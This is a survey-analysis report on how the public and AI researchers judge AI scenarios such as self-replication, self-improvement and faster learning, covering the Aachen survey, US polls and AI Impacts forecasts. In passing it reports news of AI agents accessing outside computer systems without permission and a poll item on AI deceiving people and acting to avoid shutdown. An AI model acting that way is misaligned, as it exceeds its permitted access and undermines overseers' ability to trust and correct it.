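Media coverage could explain why the public found superhuman abilities fairly plausible. The research that Brauner and colleagues review is mixed on whether this coverage is mostly hopeful or mostly frightening. Some of it describes news reports that emphasize the benefits of AI and portray it as superior to people. Another study found more coverage and more negative headlines after the launch of ChatGPT. Both kinds of coverage make AI seem powerful but include little about how well it does specific tasks, such as reading X-rays. The timing also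 fits, since Petrova dates the survey to early 2023, during the surge of reports about language models. However, the published results don't compare people who follow AI news with people who don't, so this explanation is plausible but hasn't been tested directly.

Professional interest is another possibility, which Brauner and colleagues give little attention. People who work on AI have good reasons to expect it to be useful, and they may well profit from it. In a Pew Research Center survey (2025), 76 percent of AI experts expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24 percent of US adults. In the Aachen survey, the academics saw little danger to their own careers. Their personal risk score for "threatens my professional future" was -13.3, while the public's was 15.1.

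Self-interest is a weaker explanation for the likelihood scores. Wanting their field to look important should make academics more willing to say that AI will learn faster than humans, but they were no more confident of this than the public was. They may have been wary of claims that sound like science fiction, which could be more embarrassing for a researcher than for anyone else.

Age probably explains some of the difference in risk and benefit scores. The academics' median age was about 15 years lower than the public's, and within the public sample older people saw more risk and less benefit. If age has the same effect among academics, it would account for roughly 6 of the 15 points between the groups' average risk scores, and 6 of the 20 points for benefit. Brauner did not find a link between age and likelihood scores, so age probably doesn't explain the difference in those. The higher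 share of men among the academics doesn't help explain the differences either, since gender had no noticeable effect on likelihood, risk or benefit scores.

Education could also play a part, as only 27 percent of the public sample had a university degree. The highly educated Germans in *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* rated fast learning as very useful (81.0) and self-recreation as somewhat useful, which is closer to the academics' ratings than to the public's. If a larger sample gave the same result, it would suggest that the academics' optimism has less to do with knowing about AI than with the traits of people who go to university. This sample had only about seven answers per statement, which is enough to justify a larger study but not to draw that conclusion.

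Finally, the groups may have understood the statements differently. The ambiguity of "recreate" and the translation are the most obvious possible causes, but even plain wording can have surprising effects. "Is more intelligent than humans" and "is ahead of humans in its abilities" seem to mean nearly the same thing, yet the academics gave the first a likelihood of -5.9 and the second 25.0, and their benefit scores differed by 34 points. Since only about 20 academics rated each, this could be chance. The public's likelihood scores for the two were 12 points apart, which with over 200 raters each is nearly two standard errors. Perhaps "abilities" made people think of particular skills, in which computers have been ahead for decades, while "intelligent" made them think of a whole mind. If so, a difference of 10 or 20 points on a short statement about AI may be due as much to the choice of noun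 as to what people expect to happen.

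## How risk and benefit combine into approval or disapproval

People who think a technology is risky usually also think it isn't very useful. This puzzled researchers for a long time, because one would expect risk and benefit to be unrelated, or to rise together, since few people put up with something both dangerous and useless. The public in the Aachen survey rated AI that "can recreate itself" as risky and rather useless, and may have rated it useless partly because they thought it was risky.

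### The affect heuristic

In 1994 Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic linked the pattern to a person's general feeling about a technology. On this view, someone who dislikes nuclear power judges both its dangers and its usefulness by that dislike, so the dangers seem large and the electricity seems unimportant. Psychologists call this shortcut the affect heuristic, where "affect" means a feeling that something is good or bad.

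*The affect heuristic in judgments of risks and benefits* (Finucane et al., 2000) reports two experiments that tested the idea. In the first, people had little time to answer, and the inverse link between risk and benefit became stronger, as one would expect if people rely on feelings when they can't think for long. In the second, people received information about only one of the two. Those told that a technology's risk was high, for example, tended to rate its benefit lower, which they would have no reason to do if they judged risk and benefit separately.

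In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (2022), Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. The participants rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a short text about each, and then rated them again. Depending on the group, the texts described high risk, low risk, high benefit or low benefit. One text played down the benefit of natural gas by explaining that it can't replace electricity for lighting or refrigerators, which doesn't affect how dangerous gas is.

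The replication mostly confirmed the original result, except that people's risk ratings didn't change when they read that the benefit was low. If the same is true of AI, people who read that a system is dangerous might also see it as less useful, but those who read that it is useless would not see it as more dangerous.

Efendic and colleagues also point out that neither experiment proves that feelings cause the effect. A reader who learns that a power plant is dangerous might reason, without any change in feeling, that it is badly run and therefore produces less electricity. Some evidence does suggest that feelings play a role. The replication found signs that the link can depend on people's mood, even when the mood has nothing to do with the technology, and an earlier study found that a bad mood strengthens the link.

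### Risk and benefit in the Aachen survey

Brauner and colleagues separately averaged each person's risk and benefit ratings over the 15 statements they saw. In the public sample, the two averages had a correlation of -0.64, where -1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. The preprint gives a much weaker correlation of -0.295 for the academics. The margins of error run from -0.67 to -0.60 for the public and from -0.45 to -0.12 for the academics, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

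Petrova describes both groups as showing the affect heuristic. This is plausible, but nothing in the survey was designed to change people's feelings, so it shows only that their ratings of risk and benefit are correlated. The academics may have judged risk and benefit more independently because they know more about the technology. Or they may have differed less from one another in their overall attitude to AI, which would also weaken the correlation. Extra time to think doesn't explain the difference, since the academics' median time for the survey was 9.5 minutes, slightly less than the public's.

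The difference between the groups almost disappears when one compares statements instead of people. Statements rated riskier on average tended to be rated less beneficial, with a correlation of -0.53 for the academics and -0.52 for the public. This pattern doesn't require a mental shortcut, because anyone who thinks carefully about "is misused by criminals" will conclude that it is risky and not useful. The correlations across individuals are better evidence of a general attitude, because they show that people who found AI riskier than others did also tended to find it less useful.

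### Working out the verdict on each scenario

The team then calculated how a statement's average risk and benefit relate to its attributed value. They used linear regression, which finds the weights that fit best across all 71 statements:

public: value = 0.014 − 0.504 × risk + 0.710 × benefit

academics: value = −0.070 − 0.483 × risk + 0.795 × benefit

The scores enter as fractions, so a risk of 51.8 becomes 0.518. For the public's ratings of "can recreate itself", the calculation is

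0.014 − 0.504 × 0.518 + 0.710 × (−0.127) = −0.337

This gives a score of -33.7, and the public's actual score was -33.9. The table shows the same calculation, in points, for both groups and both scenarios.

| Scenario and group | Starting value | Effect of risk | Effect of benefit | Calculated value | Actual value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recreates itself, public | 1.4 | -26.1 | -9.0 | -33.7 | -33.9 |
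| Recreates itself, academics | -7.0 | -29.0 | 14.9 | -21.1 | -30.7 |
| Learns faster, public | 1.4 | -17.4 | 15.3 | -0.7 | -3.6 |
| Learns faster, academics | -7.0 | -4.2 | 35.3 | 24.1 | 16.0 |

The academics and the public reached nearly the same verdict on self-recreation, but for different reasons. Risk lowered both groups' scores by a similar amount. The academics saw some benefit and the public saw none, which by itself should have made the academics 24 points more favourable. But the academics' equation has a constant about 8 points lower than the public's, and their actual score was almost 10 points lower than their equation predicts.

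Those last 10 points are probably not meaningful, because the academics' equation is typically off by about 12 points and the public's by about 4, judging by the published averages. The agreement between the groups is also less exact than it looks, because the standard error of the gap in value is about 13 points. Across all 71 statements, the academics' value ratings were 16 points higher than the public's, and the real gap on self-recreation could easily be that large.

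For fast learning, the groups differed mainly because the academics saw little risk and a lot of benefit. The public saw a moderate amount of both, and these almost cancelled out.

Based on the starting values, an academic would typically judge a statement about 8 points more harshly than a member of the public who gave it the same risk and benefit ratings. Putting the academics' average risk (19.3) and benefit (15.3) into the public's equation gives a value of +2.5, whereas their own equation gives -4.2. The academics were more positive about AI than the public because they saw less risk and more benefit in it, and they would have been more positive still if they had combined those ratings into an overall judgment the way the public did.

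Brauner and colleagues conclude instead that academics give risk less weight than the public does. The equations for statements don't support this, since the weights for risk are almost equal (0.483 and 0.504) and the difference between the weights for benefit could be due to chance. To compare the groups, the team added a term for group membership, which detects a constant difference in level but not a difference in weights.

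The comparison of individuals supports their conclusion better. In that comparison, risk had a weight of 0.20 for academics and 0.36 for the public, while the weights of benefit were closer, at 0.62 and 0.70. An academic who saw more risk in AI than their colleagues did was therefore only slightly more negative about it overall. A person's average risk and benefit ratings accounted for 82 percent of the variation in value among the public, but only 55 percent among the academics. Something else evidently affected the academics' verdicts, possibly optimism about progress. Academics who thought the developments were more likely also approved of them more (a correlation of 0.39), while the public showed almost no such link (0.04).

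### Reasoning, or one feeling measured three times

The public's equation accounts for about 96 percent of the variation in value between statements. But it describes averages over many people, in which individual differences mostly cancel out, and it would fit any one person's answers much less well. We therefore can't conclude from the close fit that each person weighs the advantages and disadvantages of a scenario and adds them up.

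The close fit is also less impressive because "useful" and "positive" mean nearly the same thing to someone answering quickly. Benefit and value correlated at 0.90 across the statements, so benefit alone accounts for 82 percent of the variation in value.

A regression also cannot show which rating came first, because the same data would fit either order. The equation treats risk and benefit as inputs and value as the result. Under the affect heuristic, people start with an overall feeling and base their risk and benefit ratings on it.

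However, a single feeling can't explain all of the ratings. If it did, risk and benefit would be almost perfect opposites, but their correlation is -0.52, so they share only about 27 percent of their variation. The public rated AI that creates valuable works of art as low in risk (-11.2) but useless (-37.6), and AI that supervises people's behaviour in public as quite risky (45.8) but not useless (4.1). People must have had at least two partly separate impressions of each statement, one of danger and one of usefulness, and the value rating mostly reflects those two.

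Careful reasoning might also lead people to disregard benefits when a risk is severe, as they would usually disregard the pleasant taste of a drug that could kill them. Benefit would then count for less in the riskiest scenarios. Brauner tested for this by adding a term that multiplies risk by benefit, and the term was not significant. Risk and benefit simply seem to add up, which fits quick impressions better than careful thought. But this is only weak evidence, because the estimate was imprecise and few of the scenarios combined great danger with great benefit.

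An experiment could provide better evidence. Researchers could tell half the respondents, without mentioning safety, that a self-copying AI system can keep a hospital's software running when a data centre fails. If these respondents then rated self-replication as less risky than the others did, they would probably be answering from an overall feeling. Warning half the respondents about a danger would test whether fear makes self-replication seem less useful.

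The public's priorities for AI governance give some reason to expect that it does. When the Aachen team asked the public to choose the most important aim of AI governance, 45 percent chose human control and supervision, and 13 percent chose transparency. To someone with that priority for control, an AI that "can recreate itself" may sound already out of control, and they would then have little reason to consider its possible benefits.

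### Age, gender and familiarity with technology

People in the public sample also answered questions about their "technology readiness", which is their willingness and ability to use new technology, and their "AI readiness", which is how well prepared they feel to understand and use AI. Both are self-assessments, so they don't measure how much people actually know about AI. Brauner's 2025 analysis of the public sample in *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* compared these scores with each person's average ratings. The table shows the correlations.

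| | Risk | Benefit | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.20 | -0.18 | -0.15 |
| Technology readiness | -0.15 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| AI readiness | -0.18 | 0.27 | 0.22 |

All three traits shift risk and benefit ratings in opposite directions, as one would expect if people have a general attitude to AI. But age, gender and the two readiness scores together account for only about 6 percent of the variation in risk ratings, 10 percent in benefit and 7 percent in value, so they are poor predictors of whether someone approves of the AI scenarios.

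Older people felt less prepared for AI, which explains part of the age difference. When Brauner adjusted for readiness, the effect of age on perceived benefit fell by about 40 percent, but its effect on perceived risk by only about 20 percent. Women rated the value of the scenarios slightly lower than men did, and this difference disappeared with the same adjustment.

Brauner suggests that teaching people more about AI could reduce their worries, though the survey can't show whether knowledge or a liking for AI comes first. Even if teaching worked, the correlations suggest it would do more to convince people that AI is useful than that it is safe.

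These results apply to attitudes across all the statements. The published analysis doesn't break down the two scenarios about copying and learning by age or readiness.

### German and Chinese respondents

*Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception*, the small survey of people from Germany and China, gives a similar pair of equations. Leaving out a combined term that was close to zero in both groups, they are

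Germany: value = −0.103 − 0.337 × risk + 0.715 × benefit

China: value = 0.103 − 0.463 × risk + 0.484 × benefit

German respondents gave a scenario that was neither risky nor useful a value of about -10, while Chinese respondents gave it about +10. This difference accounts for 21 of the 32 points between the groups' average value scores (-11.9 for the Germans and 19.7 for the Chinese). The rest came from the Chinese respondents seeing less risk (3.5 against 18.4) and more benefit (21.5 against 7.1).

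The paper concludes that the Chinese participants weighed risk and benefit about equally, while the Germans paid more attention to benefit. With samples this small, the differences in the weights could be due to chance, but the difference in starting values is too large to be. One suggested reason is that people in China trust their government more, though the survey didn't measure this. Culture may not be the cause, because the groups also differed in other ways. For example, 41 of the Chinese participants were women, compared with 21 of the Germans. The paper also cites a much larger survey of 20 countries in which age, gender and education explained attitudes to AI better than national culture did.

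The results for single statements are far less reliable because few people rated each one. The table includes the smallest number of raters that fits the published averages. Each cell lists the German result first and the Chinese result second.

| "In 10 years, AI…" | Smallest possible number of raters | Expected likelihood | Personal risk | Benefit | Attributed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| can recreate itself | 7 / 8 | 28.6 / -29.2 | 38.1 / 25.0 | 23.8 / -16.7 | 0.0 / 8.3 |
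| can optimize itself | 3 / 7 | 22.2 / 9.5 | 11.1 / -14.3 | 33.3 / 61.9 | 11.1 / 28.6 |
| learns faster than humans | 7 / 11–12 | 57.1 / 60.6 | 4.8 / -13.9 | 81.0 / 48.5 | 28.6 / 44.4 |

The Chinese respondents rated self-recreation as risky and rather useless but still slightly positive overall (8.3). Their equation gives about -9, but with perhaps only eight raters, the difference could easily be due to chance.

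The two small groups agree with the much larger German public sample on only one scenario, that AI will learn faster than people. The small groups' likelihood scores were 57.1 and 60.6, and the German sample's was 60.5. The match is partly luck because the small groups had so few raters, but none of the three groups seems to have doubted the scenario much.

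## What national polls ask about AI outgrowing people

National polls about AI mostly ask whether people are worried, what they expect to happen to jobs, and how strictly the government should regulate AI. Questions about AI copying itself seem to be very rare. Questions about AI improving itself are a little more common, but they usually combine it with something else, such as a loss of human control. Polls therefore mostly provide evidence on related topics, such as whether AI already does certain jobs better than people or is developing too fast.

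The polls with the most relevant questions are American, while the public in the Aachen survey was German. Differences between their results may come from the country as well as the questions asked.

### Self-improvement as a reason not to build AI

The closest match is in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 US adults from September 29 to October 5, 2025. Respondents read a description of "Expert-level AI", which performs as well as skilled human experts on many tasks and can learn entirely new skills on its own. They then judged whether each of six risks was a good or bad reason not to develop it. For the risk labeled "systems improving without human permission" in the published results, 59 percent of respondents said it was a good reason and 24 percent said it was a bad one.

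The survey also described "Superhuman AI", which would far exceed the best human performance at almost every mental task. The abilities listed for it included "improving their own capabilities and designing even better AI systems", which is close to I. J. Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine. For this technology, 64 percent called "systems improving beyond human intervention" a good reason not to develop it, and 22 percent called it a bad one.

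Both labels combine self-improvement with a lack of human control, so people may have objected mainly to the lack of control. The German public gave "can optimize itself", which doesn't mention permission, an only slightly negative value score of -9.5.

People also gave similar answers about all twelve risks. Between 59 and 66 percent called each one a good reason not to develop AI, whether it was mass unemployment or human extinction. None of the twelve was about AI copying itself.

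In the Bryson Gillette survey, the description of Superhuman AI mentioned that many AI researchers think it could follow Expert-level AI within months or even weeks, because the systems could accelerate their own improvement. Even with this information, few respondents expected such an intelligence explosion, though most disliked the idea of AI improving itself out of human reach. The Aachen ratings of fast learning showed a similar pattern.

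### Knowing more and worrying more

Bryson Gillette also tested how well people knew what AI can already do. Among high scorers, 75 percent saw "systems improving beyond human intervention" as a good reason not to build Superhuman AI, compared with 52 percent of low scorers. Part of this gap is built into the test, which gave points for answering that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down. People who believed alarming things about AI therefore scored higher.

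The high scorers also saw more benefit. Of this group, 91 percent considered curing diseases a good reason to develop Expert-level AI, compared with 68 percent of the low scorers. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a similar pattern from the Quinnipiac University Poll's telephone interviews with 1,397 US adults from March 19 to 23, 2026. Among people who said they knew a great deal about AI, 44 percent were excited about it and 50 percent were very concerned. Among those who said they knew hardly anything, 12 percent were excited and 31 percent were very concerned.

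In the Aachen survey, people who felt better prepared for AI saw more benefit and less risk. The difference may come from the question, since feeling prepared for something is almost the same as not being very worried about it. Someone who knows a lot about AI can still be alarmed by what they know.

Older people in the Aachen sample saw more risk, but in the United States in 2026 younger people were often more negative about AI. In a Bentley University and Gallup survey reported by Semafor, nearly half of adults under 30 thought AI does more harm than good, compared with nearly four in ten of all adults. A poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC also found more concern about the pace of AI among people under 30 than among those 60 or older (*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, *Los Angeles Times*, 2026).

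Younger adults' negative views of AI don't seem to come from a low opinion of its abilities. In a poll for *The Economist* from May 29 to June 1, 2026, YouGov (2026) asked how AI compares with people at reasoning and thinking. Among adults under 45, 48 percent rated AI as equal or better and 38 percent as worse, compared with 31 percent and 47 percent of older adults.

### AI outdoing people at their jobs

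Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* offers the best comparison between the American public and experts. In August 2024, Pew surveyed 5,410 adults from a panel it recruits by randomly sampling home addresses. From August to October, it asked many of the same questions of 1,013 experts living in the United States, whom it found through lists of authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences. The expert results describe only those who responded, because there are no reliable figures on the whole profession for weighting the answers. But a thousand experts are still far better than the roughly 25 who rated each statement in the Aachen survey.

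Pew asked whether AI would do certain jobs better or worse than the people who do them for a living. Fifty-one percent of the experts and 19 percent of the public thought AI would drive better. The public was doubtful about every job on the list, with the share who thought AI would do better ranging from 10 percent for parole decisions to 26 percent for medical diagnosis. The experts were also doubtful about songwriting, where 16 percent thought AI would do better, about the same as the public's 14 percent.

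The German public, by contrast, was more confident about self-driving cars than the academics. But the Aachen statement was about whether AI will drive cars within ten years, while Pew asked whether today's AI would drive better than a professional. Someone could expect robotaxis to become common and still prefer a human driver.

The Pew results support the clearest finding of the Aachen survey, that experts expect more useful work from AI than the public does. They don't show whether the public expects more of AI in general than experts do, because Pew asked about single jobs.

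The make-up of the expert group affects some survey results more than others. Among Pew's experts, 53 percent of men and 30 percent of women were more excited than concerned about AI. The overall figure of 47 percent implies that about three-quarters of the experts were men. With equal numbers of men and women, it would have been around 42 percent, still far above the public's 11 percent. However, 60 percent of university experts had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 percent of those in private companies, so a survey of academics and a survey of industry staff would give quite different results on that question.

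Quinnipiac came closer to the growth of AI over time in its March poll, which asked whether the pace of development was "faster than you expected, not as fast as you expected, or about as fast". Fifty-one percent said faster, 38 percent about as fast, and 8 percent not as fast. If people's expectations had been right on average, about as many would have answered "not as fast" as "faster", but more than six times as many had underestimated the pace as had overestimated it. Some who answered "faster" may never have had a clear expectation, though, and may have meant only that there is a lot of news about AI.

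### How the wording shapes the answers

The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives an unusually clear example of how the alternatives in a question can affect the answers. On June 10 and 11, 2026, the institute asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies. The three policies were a ban on building AI more powerful than today's until research proves that it would be safe; "guardrails", meaning that companies must build safety measures into their most advanced models; and no regulation of AI.

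| Choice offered | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation or guardrails | 8% | 78% | 14% |
| No regulation or a ban | 17% | 63% | 19% |
| A ban or guardrails | 21% | 66% | 13% |

In the second row, 63 percent of voters favor banning more powerful AI over no regulation, but in the third, where guardrails are an option, only 21 percent favor a ban. At least 42 percent of respondents must have picked the ban over no regulation but not over guardrails. Those answers are consistent, since a ban can be someone's second choice, but a reader who sees only one of the two questions will get the wrong idea of how popular a ban is.

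The answer choices can matter as much. When Quinnipiac's March poll asked people how concerned they were about AI, 80 percent said they were very or somewhat concerned. About ten days later, YouGov asked 1,099 adults which words described their feelings about advances in AI and let them tick as many as they liked. In that poll, 47 percent ticked "concerned" and 54 percent ticked "cautious". Opinion can hardly have changed that much in ten days. Someone who is slightly uneasy will probably answer "somewhat concerned" when asked directly, but may prefer a milder word when the list includes one. Quinnipiac also used telephone interviews, which could account for some of the difference.

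A "not sure" option mostly affects the public's results, because experts choose it less often. When Pew asked whether AI was more likely to benefit or harm them personally, 33 percent of the public and 9 percent of the experts were unsure. Another 43 percent of the public and 15 percent of the experts said harm was more likely, a gap of 28 points. Excluding unsure respondents, those figures rise to 64 and 16 percent, a gap of 48 points. The Aachen survey had no "not sure" option.

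Some polls explain the subject before asking questions. The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gave 1,202 adults a long briefing, including the warning from some experts that highly autonomous AI "could become uncontrollable by humans" and the view of others that such concerns are exaggerated. It then presented arguments for and against each policy. An argument for testing AI programs before their release convinced 83 percent, and an argument against testing then convinced 60 percent, so at least 43 percent found both convincing. The same program's *Survey on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gave 3,610 registered voters much the same kind of introduction.

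Results like these show what people might think after hearing a debate, which is useful for policy but is not what most people think on an ordinary day. No comparison group answered without the warnings, so their effect on the answers is hard to judge. Bryson Gillette's description of a leap within weeks evidently didn't convince most of its respondents, so people don't simply repeat a poll's introduction.

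Polls also differ in the time frames they ask about. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities (2023) asked 2,444 adults about the risk of human extinction within 10 years and within 50. A person can reasonably think something is unlikely by 2033 but likely by 2073, and a survey that asked about only one of those dates would miss this. Bryson Gillette avoided this problem by asking when each kind of AI would arrive, with answers from "already exists" to "never", plus "not sure".

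### Wanting a rule and expecting the danger

Many of the most widely quoted results are about policy and show little about what people expect to happen. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 82 percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. An earlier YouGov survey for the same institute found that 63 percent wanted regulation to prevent superintelligent AI altogether, according to PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI*. Someone who thinks such AI is impossible can agree with both, since they would not expect the rules to affect them.

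Another statement in the institute's poll combines a belief with a policy. It says that "there is a serious risk of losing control of these systems" and that Congress should ensure this risk is addressed. Eighty-four percent of respondents agreed. People who doubted the risk but favored congressional oversight of AI could not answer accurately.

Even a clear statement of belief may not mean much to the person making it. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), Jain reports on a poll of 3,008 registered voters from May 29 to June 3, 2026. Of those voters, 27 percent thought human extinction because of AI was likely, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. The voters who thought extinction was likely but didn't name AI made up 25 percent of the total, or about nine in ten of those who expected extinction. They may think it is far away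 or that nobody can prevent it, but it is also easy to answer "likely" to a pollster without having thought about what it would mean.

The Future of Life Institute, which published Bryson Gillette's survey, campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, and the AI Policy Institute, another sponsor, argues for stronger regulation. Their advocacy is a reason to read their questions carefully, but their general results are consistent with those of other pollsters. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults considered it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control. Quinnipiac found 86 percent support in September 2026 for requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development. The AI Policy Institute also published all three of its paired questions, including the one in which the ban did badly.

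### Did opinion move in 2025 and 2026?

From July to September 2026, news reports described AI agents that had accessed outside computer systems without permission. Measuring whether these reports changed people's minds requires a question that the same pollster asked in the same words before and after they appeared.

Quinnipiac has asked three times whether AI will do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives, most recently in a second poll titled *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30.

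| Effect of AI on day-to-day life | April 2025 | March 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More harm than good | 44% | 55% | 53% |
| More good than harm | 38% | 34% | 34% |
| No opinion | 18% | 11% | 13% |

Opinion became clearly more negative in the year before the reports, then stayed about the same. The fall from 55 to 53 percent is well within the margin of error. Much of the earlier change involved people without an opinion, whose share fell by 7 points, while the share of optimists fell by 4. In the Bentley-Gallup survey, the share seeing more harm than good also rose, from 31 percent to nearly 40 percent in 2026. Gallup (2026) notes that attitudes had improved over the previous two years.

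A question about daily life is not a very sensitive test of whether people fear losing control of AI, though. A person could read that AI agents had broken into a company's computers, become much more afraid of losing control of AI, and still expect AI to affect their daily life the same way. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, but the March release has no comparable figure.

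Being concerned that something could happen is a much weaker claim than thinking it likely, so the 73 percent does not show that fear has nearly tripled since the spring, when 27 percent of voters considered extinction likely. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a September Politico poll in which most Americans accepted that AI could destroy humanity, which is also a weaker claim than thinking it likely.

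Polls on the pace of AI are also hard to compare. In January 2026, 59 percent of respondents told Fox News that AI was moving too quickly, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The share was 71 percent in a May Economist/YouGov poll, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026), and 64 percent in the AP-NORC poll published in October. The differences probably reflect the pollsters' different questions and samples rather than a rise in worry before the incidents and a fall after them.

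Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that confidence in AI to act in the public interest was 46 percent in August 2026, almost the same as in late 2024. Over that time, however, it fell from 56 to 44 percent among Democrats and rose from 45 to 56 percent among Republicans. These opposite shifts probably had more to do with politics than with anything AI systems did.

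The best way to measure changes in opinion is to question the same people again. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed the same 1,241 adults in February and March 2026 and again from June 16 to July 19. The second round ended just as the reports began, so a third could show who changed their minds afterwards.

In the September polls, taken after the incidents, people worried more about humans misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents. CBS News, in *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), found the same order in a YouGov poll of 2,051 adults from September 16 to 18. Most worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, but even more worried about people misusing it. People also seem to prefer slowing AI development to stopping it. Quinnipiac offered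 four views on what US companies should do, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down, while 30 percent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated.

### Percentages and average ratings

These percentages can't be converted directly into Aachen scores, which are average ratings and so depend on how strongly people leaned as well as how many gave each answer.

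Quinnipiac's question about human survival can illustrate the difference. The answers were 38 percent very concerned, 35 percent somewhat, 14 percent not so concerned and 11 percent not at all. If these count as +100, +33, -33 and -100, the average among those who answered is

(38 × 100 + 35 × 33 − 14 × 33 − 11 × 100) ÷ 98 ≈ +35

But with the same 73 percent concerned, the average score could have been anywhere from about -1 to +66. It would be lowest if all of them were only somewhat concerned and everyone else was not concerned at all, and highest if all of them were very concerned and everyone else was "not so concerned".

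Converting a score to a percentage is just as uncertain. The German public's likelihood score for "can recreate itself" was 21.2. With the six box scores that the Aachen team apparently used, anywhere from 41 to 91 percent of people could have ticked a box on the "will happen" side, so the average doesn't show whether a majority expected it. The score of 60.5 for "learns faster than humans" does show that a majority expected it, because at least 70 percent must have leaned towards "will happen".

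The Program for Public Consultation asked people both to rate a proposal to test AI programs before release and to say whether they favoured it. On a scale from 0 to 10, 70 percent rated it above 5, 15 percent below 5 and 15 percent exactly 5, which the scale described as "just tolerable". When they then had to choose, 79 percent were in favour and 20 percent against. Most of those who had answered 5 apparently favoured the proposal, which could not be known from their ratings alone.

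The order of the answers and the direction of a gap are safer to compare across surveys than the size of a gap. Both Pew and the Aachen team found experts more confident than the public about AI in loan decisions, even though they used different scales. The sizes of their gaps can't be compared because one is a difference in the percentage of people and the other is a difference in points on a rating scale.

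## What AI researchers say about AI that improves itself

Researchers have answered more precise questions about self-improvement than the public has. The AI Impacts project has run the longest series of surveys, polling authors from leading AI conferences four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers that 2,778 of them gave in October 2023. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which AI Impacts published in September 2026, reports the fourth survey, which respondents answered in December 2024.

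### Would self-improvement run away?

*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* asked each participant one of three questions about an intelligence explosion, the runaway improvement that Good predicted. The first question presented the argument that if AI systems do "nearly all research and development", improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI, and that this feedback loop could make progress more than ten times as fast in less than five years. Participants rated how likely the argument was to be "broadly correct", and the median answer was "41-60%", or about as likely to be right as wrong.

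The second question was about what follows "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median researcher saw a 10 percent chance that AI would be vastly better than humans two years after that point, and a 60 percent chance after 30 years. For the third question, participants estimated the chance that technological progress worldwide would speed up dramatically over the same two periods.

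The first two results may be compatible, though an explosion that is about as likely as not would seem to imply more than a 10 percent chance of vastly better AI within two years. Different people answered the two questions, and the argument is only that a feedback loop *could* speed things up. A researcher can accept that and still expect obstacles such as a shortage of chips or experiments that take months to run. Grace and colleagues conclude that the median participant didn't expect a rapid acceleration overall but took the possibility seriously.

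The answers had hardly changed since 2016. In all three surveys, the median for the argument was "41-60%" and the two-year figure was 10 percent. Over the same period, researchers' date for high-level machine intelligence moved 14 years earlier, so they apparently changed their minds about when machines would match people but not about what would happen next. A small change in their views on the argument could have gone unnoticed, though, because that answer range covers 20 percentage points.

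None of the three questions mentions copying. This omission is strange because an AI that can do a good researcher's job matters much more if a company can run ten thousand copies of it.

By October 2026, some researchers thought self-improvement had already arrived. Playtech's Romanian news report *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* gives the results of a survey by the news site Cybernews of 103 people who had published or contributed to AI papers. About 26 percent said recursive self-improvement already exists, 21 percent expected it within two years, 35 percent expected it in three to 25 years, and 3 percent said it would never happen.

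That 26 percent is 27 people, and the margin of error would be 8 or 9 points even if the respondents were a random sample. The definition had an easier requirement, that a system contribute to building a better version of itself, and a harder one, that the new version be able to continue the process with little human help. Someone who uses AI to write code for training the next model might consider the first requirement met and answer "already exists" without thinking much about the second.

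In the same survey, 30 percent found it very plausible that a self-improving system would be a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33 percent found it somewhat plausible.

### How the wording moved the dates

AI Impacts asks about human-level AI in two ways. Some participants estimate when machines will be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and others estimate when every *occupation* will be fully automatable. The table shows the year in which each combined forecast reaches a 50 percent chance. The 2024 figures come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the newest survey.

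| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The researchers put the date when machines can do every job more than half a century after the date when they can do every task, even though jobs consist of tasks and machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large, but the definitions and the way the questions were asked may both contribute. Perhaps "every occupation" made people think of judges, priests and nurses, while "every task" made them think of work like writing code. Small differences in wording may also have affected the Aachen ratings.

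Between the 2023 and 2024 surveys, the date for tasks moved by five years and the date for occupations moved by 18 years in the same direction. That shared direction is better evidence than either date by itself. The dates 2042 and 2098 differ mostly because they answer different questions, so quoting only one gives an incomplete picture.

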